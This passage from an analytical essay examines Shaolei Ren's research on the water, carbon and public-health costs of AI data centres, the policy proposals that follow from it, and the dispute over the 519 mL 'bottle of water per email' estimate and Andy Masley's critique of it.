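The rule gives sensible results only if it measures harm rather than litres. If the efficient site were beside a large lake and the other in a desert, the split would move water use from the lake to the desert. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in the full paper of the same title, allow for this by giving water more weight in drought-prone regions. The paper leaves the choice of weights to local environmental assessments.

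Li and Ren say the method adds only marginally to operating costs. Hajiesmaili and colleagues simulated ten data centres around the world. The version that works without knowledge of the future cost $33,752 in energy, 16 per cent more than the cheapest schedule but far less than the $45,535 for the schedule with the lowest carbon emissions. It also reduced water use at the worst-hit site from 1.71 to 1.37 times the average. This is a meaningful improvement in balance at a moderate price, though 16 per cent would matter to a company with a large electricity bill.

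Health-informed computing doesn't include this safeguard. Its formula adds up health costs across all regions and has no term for the worst-hit one, so it could send more and more work to the area with the lowest health cost per kilowatt-hour. Ren's group could add the fairness term to the formula, but that would probably shrink the 25 per cent saving.

### What Ren asks of governments

Ren has presented this work to several international bodies. In July 2024 he spoke about carbon and water on a UN Environment Programme panel on AI governance and environmental impact, according to *Professor joins UN panel on environmental impacts of AI* (Danelski, 2024). The other panellists included Google's director of sustainability and an official from Germany's environment ministry. The audience was a subgroup of the committee that represents member states at the UN Environment Assembly.

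By early 2025 Ren had added health to his case. His slides on the UN Trade and Development website, *The Uneven Distribution of AI's Environmental and Public Health Costs*, show that a fifth of the US population bore about half of data centres' health costs between 2019 and 2023. He concentrates on AI data centres because they are large and flexible, and because the locations companies choose now will affect public health for many years.

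Most of Ren's specific requests are aimed at companies. He wants them to report air pollutants and health effects, consider both when they choose sites and buy electricity, and schedule work so that no region bears too much of the harm. He asks less of governments, telling Krietzberg that it is "hard to push for the regulations" and that incentives might be an easier start. He cited California bills that would give tax breaks to data centres that meet an efficiency standard. He also wants an agreed way to express environmental costs in money, so that officials can weigh them against AI's benefits.

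The Federation of American Scientists' memo, which uses projections from the health study, goes much further:

- Congress should have the EPA develop a reporting framework that requires data centres to publish the air pollution from their generators and electricity use.
- States should assess health effects before and after construction, including effects across state lines.
- Local governments should use zoning to keep data centres from clustering in places that already have heavy pollution.

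Environmental and planning authorities would do nearly all of this work, and it isn't obvious that AI regulators need to be involved. A turbine pollutes just as much when the servers it powers aren't running AI, and Muller attributes a quarter of data centres' total damage, including greenhouse gases, to cryptocurrency mining. The best argument for an AI rule is the flexibility that Ren points to. An air quality agency can limit what one site emits, but only the developer decides which of its sites will train the next model, so a rule for developers could govern a decision that a site permit can't.

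Health estimates have had some influence on local decisions. In Fluvanna County, Virginia, Cork's analysis shaped the debate before the planning commission voted to recommend rejecting a gas plant expansion, according to Harvard Chan School. Federal policy has moved away from such estimates. Ren had told Krietzberg that health costs were a dependable measure because the method had changed little between administrations in nearly 20 years. But in January 2026 the EPA stopped calculating the health care savings from limiting air pollution and began to consider only the cost to industry, according to Center for Health Journalism's *The AI data center boom will harm the health of communities*. The change doesn't weaken COBRA's science, but it makes a federal rule based on health costs much less likely for now.

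### Ren's work and the debate over AI risk

People who work on AI policy disagree about which dangers deserve attention first, and some give priority to harms that are already happening. Li and Ren cite the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, which has compared the uneven spread of AI's environmental costs to "historical practices of settler colonialism and racial capitalism". Kneese and Strubell (2025), in *A Holistic Framework for Measuring and Reporting AI’s Impacts*, make a more technical case for reporting standards, close to Ren's. Ren's work is most useful to this side of the debate because it provides figures for harms that people had mostly described in words.

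Others worry most about losing control of AI systems more capable than people. Nate Soares argues in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an episode of the podcast The Great Simplification, that artificial superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Local bans on data centres would do little to reduce that danger, because a developer could train the same model elsewhere. Ren's proposals wouldn't reduce it either. Moving a model's training from Iowa to Oregon wouldn't make it less capable, and Ren told Krietzberg that his proposals need not be a roadblock to the industry's growth.

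A third group wants to deal with both kinds of risk together. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, considers the choice between AI ethics and AI safety a false one, according to the notes to *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on why AI labs are playing dice*. Creutzig, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Governing artificial intelligence for planetary health*, call for coordinated regulation of AI's social, environmental and safety risks, and say regulators could address all three by controlling data, energy and computing power. Reporting each site's electricity use, for example, would allow better health estimates and could also show a safety regulator where a developer has enough computing power to train a very large model.

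Ren gives no view on catastrophic risk in his interview with Krietzberg or his UN slides, and his 2024 TED talk was about water. His university profile mentions "safeguarding AI", but the phrase there refers to making AI fair and reliable in high-stakes uses. He told Krietzberg that AI's benefits to society, especially in science and medicine, outweigh its energy, water and health costs, but that uses such as misinformation do more harm than good. He added that the communities that bear the costs often don't receive the benefits. In his recent papers, he takes no position for or against building data centres.

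## The dispute over Ren's figures and the size of the problem

The figure that did most to make Ren's work famous is also his weakest. On 18 September 2024, The Washington Post published Verma and Tan's *A Bottle of Water Per Email*, which reported that ChatGPT consumed a bottle of water (519 mL) to write one 100-word email with GPT-4, the model OpenAI had released in March 2023. Ren had calculated this for an average American data centre.

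The article assumed 140 Wh of electricity per email, 35 times the 4 Wh per request in Ren's GPT-3 work. The water factors barely changed. With the US averages from the GPT-3 example, 0.14 kWh comes to 517 mL, of which only 77 mL evaporates at the data centre. This matches the article's bottle figure only if the 140 Wh already includes the building's overheads. The figure therefore depends almost entirely on the 140 Wh, and Ren published no derivation of it. The Post's methodology note cited *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, but that paper's estimate was for GPT-3.

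### Where the 140 Wh may have come from

The 140 Wh figure fails two simple checks. The blogger hauntsaninja compared it with OpenAI's prices in *WaPo is very wrong on ChatGPT energy use*. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, 140 Wh costs 0.84 cents, but OpenAI charged only 0.06 to 0.12 cents for that much text. It would have spent $7 to $14 on electricity for every dollar it took in. The figure also implies an implausible total. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion queries a day in 2025, according to Deseret News (2026). At 140 Wh each, those queries would use 128 TWh a year, half of Muller's estimate for all US data centres.

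In May 2026 Andy Masley, a former physics teacher and prominent critic of claims about AI's water use, tried to infer the number's origin from things Ren had said elsewhere. On a podcast, Ren had said that GPT-4 was commonly believed to have 1.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and that he had interpolated its energy use from smaller open models. He added that writing two emails took enough energy to drive a Tesla Model 3 for a mile, which is about 137 Wh per email.

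Ren's group had also estimated that Llama-3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, used 17 Wh to write 500 words. That is 5.1 Wh for 150 words. GPT-4's rumoured size is about 26 times Llama's, and 26 times 5.1 Wh is 133 Wh, close to the Post's figure. Masley found four likely errors in such a calculation:

| Suspected step | Masley's objection | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling energy by GPT-4's total parameters | Only about 280 billion were probably active for each token | 6 times |
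| Scaling Llama's energy in proportion to the length of the answer | Tests on a similar model suggest that the longer answer needed only about 25 per cent more | 1.5 times |
| Starting from a Microsoft hardware test | Commercial services run models far more efficiently | 4 to 20 times |
| Using the energy for about 150 words for a 100-word email | The shorter email needs less | 1.5 times |

The errors multiply to a factor of 54 to 270, which Masley rounds to 50 to 250. The corrected energy would be 0.5 to 2.6 Wh. He concedes that the errors are not fully independent. He also treats energy as rising slowly with length in one step and in direct proportion to it in another, reasoning that GPT-4 is much larger than Llama. Without those two steps, the factor is still 24 to 120.

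Ren has since given a different account. He told Sentient Media, for its article *Everyone's Talking About ChatGPT's Water Use*, that the energy figure came from the mid-2024 version of EcoLogits, an online tool that estimates the energy use of AI services, and that the water factors came from company disclosures. This is plausible because EcoLogits gave very high figures for GPT-4. Science Feedback's *Training and using ChatGPT uses a lot of energy*, a fact check of a claim from February 2025, got 55 Wh from the tool for a single tweet.

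EcoLogits also scaled energy by model size. Its makers told RESET, in *Ecologits Estimates Resource Consumption of Language Models*, that energy per token rose in line with parameter count in open models, and that they used leaks to extend the pattern to closed ones. Masley may therefore have been right about the general method but wrong about who applied it. If so, his two factors of 1.5 no longer apply, because they concern Ren's supposed use of the Llama figure.

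### Outdated, or wrong from the start

Ren no longer defends the bottle estimate as a description of current AI. He told Sentient Media that it was "time-specific, assumption-based" and that nobody should use it for AI in general or for today's systems. In May 2026, Masley, who had exchanged emails with Ren, relayed a replacement estimate of about 15 mL of water for an average chatbot request, with roughly 5 mL of that used on site.

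Ren's public statements confirm the first part but give no such figure. In June 2026 he told Deseret News that ChatGPT is several models, that outsiders don't know how efficient they are, and that "it's just never correct to say, 'AI uses this much water'". The 15 mL figure also warrants caution because it is almost exactly the old bottle figure divided by 33, the efficiency gain that Google reported for Gemini and that Ren cited to Sentient Media. If he got the new number by scaling down the old one, it carries over the old error.

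Other current estimates are lower. The EcoLogits tool now gives 6.11 mL for an email written with ChatGPT 5.5, including water used at power plants. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), Masley said he defers to independent experts such as EcoLogits. Ren says the 140 Wh figure also came from EcoLogits.

Ren has explained the drop in two ways. He told Knowable Magazine, whose article Nautilus republished, that models had become more efficient, which would mean the bottle figure was once about right. But he attributed EcoLogits' lower figure to "methodological changes and newer data sources", which suggests that the earlier figure was wrong. The evidence favours the second explanation. Only weeks after the Post's article, Goedecke's *Talking to ChatGPT costs 5ml of water, not 500ml* (2024) reached a figure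 a hundred times lower. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* later estimated about 0.3 Wh for a typical query to GPT-4o, though that was a newer and probably much smaller model. Masley's best check applies to GPT-4 itself. Its servers drew about 10 kW, so an email that took 140 Wh would have occupied a whole server for 50 seconds, but in practice each server handled many requests at once.

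### How small the national share is

Masley argues in *The AI Water Issue Is Fake* that AI's water use is trivial nationally and per user, and rarely a problem for towns. By his count, US data centres and the power plants that supply them consumed 200 to 250 million gallons of fresh water a day in 2023, about 0.2 per cent of the national total of 132 billion. The data centres themselves consumed 50 million gallons, or 0.04 per cent, which is about 3 per cent of what the golf industry uses. Most of the centres' computing was unrelated to AI. Even if their electricity use triples by 2030, their on-site water consumption would be only 0.12 per cent of the country's current total.

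Masley's figure of 0.2 per cent looks too low by the usual accounting, and is roughly right only if evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs is excluded. The Water Foundation's totals, about 230 billion gallons a year, come to 630 million gallons a day, or nearly 0.5 per cent. Even that is a small share for an industry that supports nearly everything people do online.

Masley has a good argument for excluding evaporation from reservoirs, which is the same whether or not a data centre buys the dams' electricity. Excluding it lowers the estimated water use of a GPT-3 request from 47.5 mL to about 5.5 mL in Washington State, and from 16.9 mL to about 9.5 mL for the US average. This is the right adjustment for estimating how much water an extra request uses. It is less clearly right for dividing existing water use among everyone who benefits from the dams, which is closer to what Li and colleagues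 did. They disclosed that they included reservoirs.

Jonathan Koomey, who has studied data centres' energy use for more than 25 years, told WIRED that he increasingly doubts whether their footprints should include off-site water at all, because people rarely count it for other industries. That is a fair objection to comparing a data centre's full footprint with a factory's on-site use. But leaving out off-site water would hide the trade-off between saving water on site and using more at power plants.

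These choices can affect an estimate more than differences between the data centres do. In *Estimating data center water use*, Masanet (2026) reviewed 31 studies and showed that differences in study design could change a US estimate about 24-fold. Many of the studies were unclear about how they treated hydropower. Researchers could avoid much of the argument by giving totals with and without reservoirs.

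The argument is hard to rebut when applied to an individual user. Masley puts the average American's water footprint at 422 gallons (about 1,600 litres) a day, mostly from food, manufactured goods and electricity. Even at 15 mL per request, a user would have to make more than a thousand requests a day to raise that by 1 per cent.

Masley's local evidence is also stronger than many news reports suggest. He compares the estimated 905 million gallons of water that all of Arizona's data centres use each year with the 29 billion used by golf courses in Maricopa County alone, and calculates that the data centres bring in about 50 times as much tax revenue per gallon. In a widely reported case in Georgia, sediment from the construction of a Meta data centre made nearby residents' taps run dry before the centre began operating. Masley found that data centres had helped to raise water costs in only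 one place, Newton County. Meta's site there uses about 2 per cent of the water, and other industries and inflation also contributed to the increase.

### Why place and season matter

Ren accepts that the national total is small, and Han and colleagues call it "relatively modest". But in *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers* (Ren, 2026), he told Vermont legislators, "There is no 'national reservoir'". A surplus in Michigan does not help a town in Arizona. At a science writers' conference in November 2025, covered by CASW, he correctly said that data centres' projected water use is less than ten days of leakage from the country's public water pipes but more than Rhode Island's public water supply for a year, and he called water use "much more than a single number".

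The choice of denominator matters just as much. Han and colleagues project that data centres will consume 60 to 110 billion gallons of water a year on site by 2030 if their water use per kilowatt-hour doesn't improve. That is 0.12 to 0.23 per cent of the national consumption figure Masley uses, but 4 to 7 per cent of water consumed from public systems. The second share is larger because farms, the biggest consumers, mostly don't use public systems, and because data centres evaporate about 75 per cent of the water they take, compared with about 12 per cent for other customers of public systems.

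Masley answers that treating fresh water to drinking standard costs only about a dollar per thousand gallons, and that a large, steady customer helps a utility spread its fixed costs. He cites research in which a 1 per cent increase in production lowered the cost per gallon by 0.16 per cent. The fixed-cost argument works well for a data centre that draws water all year, but one with the high peaking factors that Ren's group found buys little water for the capacity it needs, so the argument works badly there unless the utility also charges it for capacity.

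Other experts mostly agree with Ren that location matters. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell, told WIRED that data centres' water use was not a nationwide crisis, but that building in places already short of water would be "a big problem". Bloomberg found that about two-thirds of new US data centres since 2022 were in areas of high water stress. Masley found that Hao's book had overstated the water needs of a proposed Google data centre near Santiago, Chile, by a factor of about 1,000. Even after the correction, WIRED reported, the site would have needed more water than all the town's residents used, in a country with a long drought. Google dropped the project after a court ordered it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the local aquifer.

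### From "every drop matters" to using water where it helps

In 2023 Ren wrote as though using less water were always better. *How much water does AI consume?* called AI models "water guzzlers" and ended by claiming that "every drop matters". The later OECD.AI post, *There are many ways to minimise water use related to AI operations*, is much calmer, describing data centre water use as "not inherently a problem". It estimates that US data centres withdrew about 0.3 per cent of the public water supply in 2023, but adds that they can take 30 per cent or more in a few small municipalities. It recommends efficient evaporative cooling as an interim choice where water is plentiful and the local grid emits a lot of carbon.

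Ren's authorship of the later post is unconfirmed, so his papers are better evidence of how his views have changed, and they show a similar shift. Contrary to the advice to save every drop, Han and colleagues recommend a "water battery" approach, in which a data centre with enough local supply would evaporate water on hot afternoons to reduce its demand on the grid, and would switch to cooling that uses more electricity when water is short and power is plentiful.

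Ren has kept some of the earlier argument, including the concern for drought-hit regions, but has dropped the suggestion that a litre is equally worth saving everywhere. The newer position is easier to defend against Masley but harder to sum up in a slogan. It has spread far less widely than the bottle figure, which Newsweek was still repeating in February 2026.

### Weak estimates and secrecy

Critics can reasonably complain that Ren asked companies to show their figures but gave a newspaper one that nobody could check and that was at least 30 times too high. The Post's 519 mL also looked far more precise than it was. EcoLogits' makers warned that their results for closed models were imprecise, and later added minimum and maximum values to the tool. A published range, with the source of the 140 Wh, would have let others find the problem in days instead of leaving Masley to piece it together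 from a podcast 20 months later.

But the error has little effect on the rest of Ren's work. His group's findings on peak water use and health costs don't depend on the GPT-4 figure, and a town needs to know a data centre's peak demand whether generating an email uses 5 mL of water or 500 mL.

Ren's defenders can reply that secrecy made bad estimates inevitable. OpenAI had published neither GPT-4's size nor its energy use, so anyone who wanted a figure had to rely on leaks and tests of other models. Anne-Laure Ligozat, a computer scientist who studies the environmental effects of digital technology, told Science Feedback that EcoLogits' method was sound but that the missing data made its results highly uncertain. Ren had the same problem with whole data centres. Next 10's *Data centers are putting new strain on California's grid* quotes him as saying that his team had made its estimates for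 the state "pretty much in the dark".

Secrecy explains why the estimates were uncertain, but it doesn't excuse an estimate that was a hundred times too high. Goedecke had no inside information in October 2024, and OpenAI's prices were public. Secrecy better explains how long the dispute lasted, since OpenAI could have ended it at any time by publishing a measured figure with its method.

The city of The Dalles, Oregon, fought a long legal battle with The Oregonian to withhold Google's water use as a trade secret. The records showed that Google's data centres used nearly a quarter of the town's water. Google then began publishing its data centres' water use every year, so people in The Dalles no longer needed an outsider's estimate.
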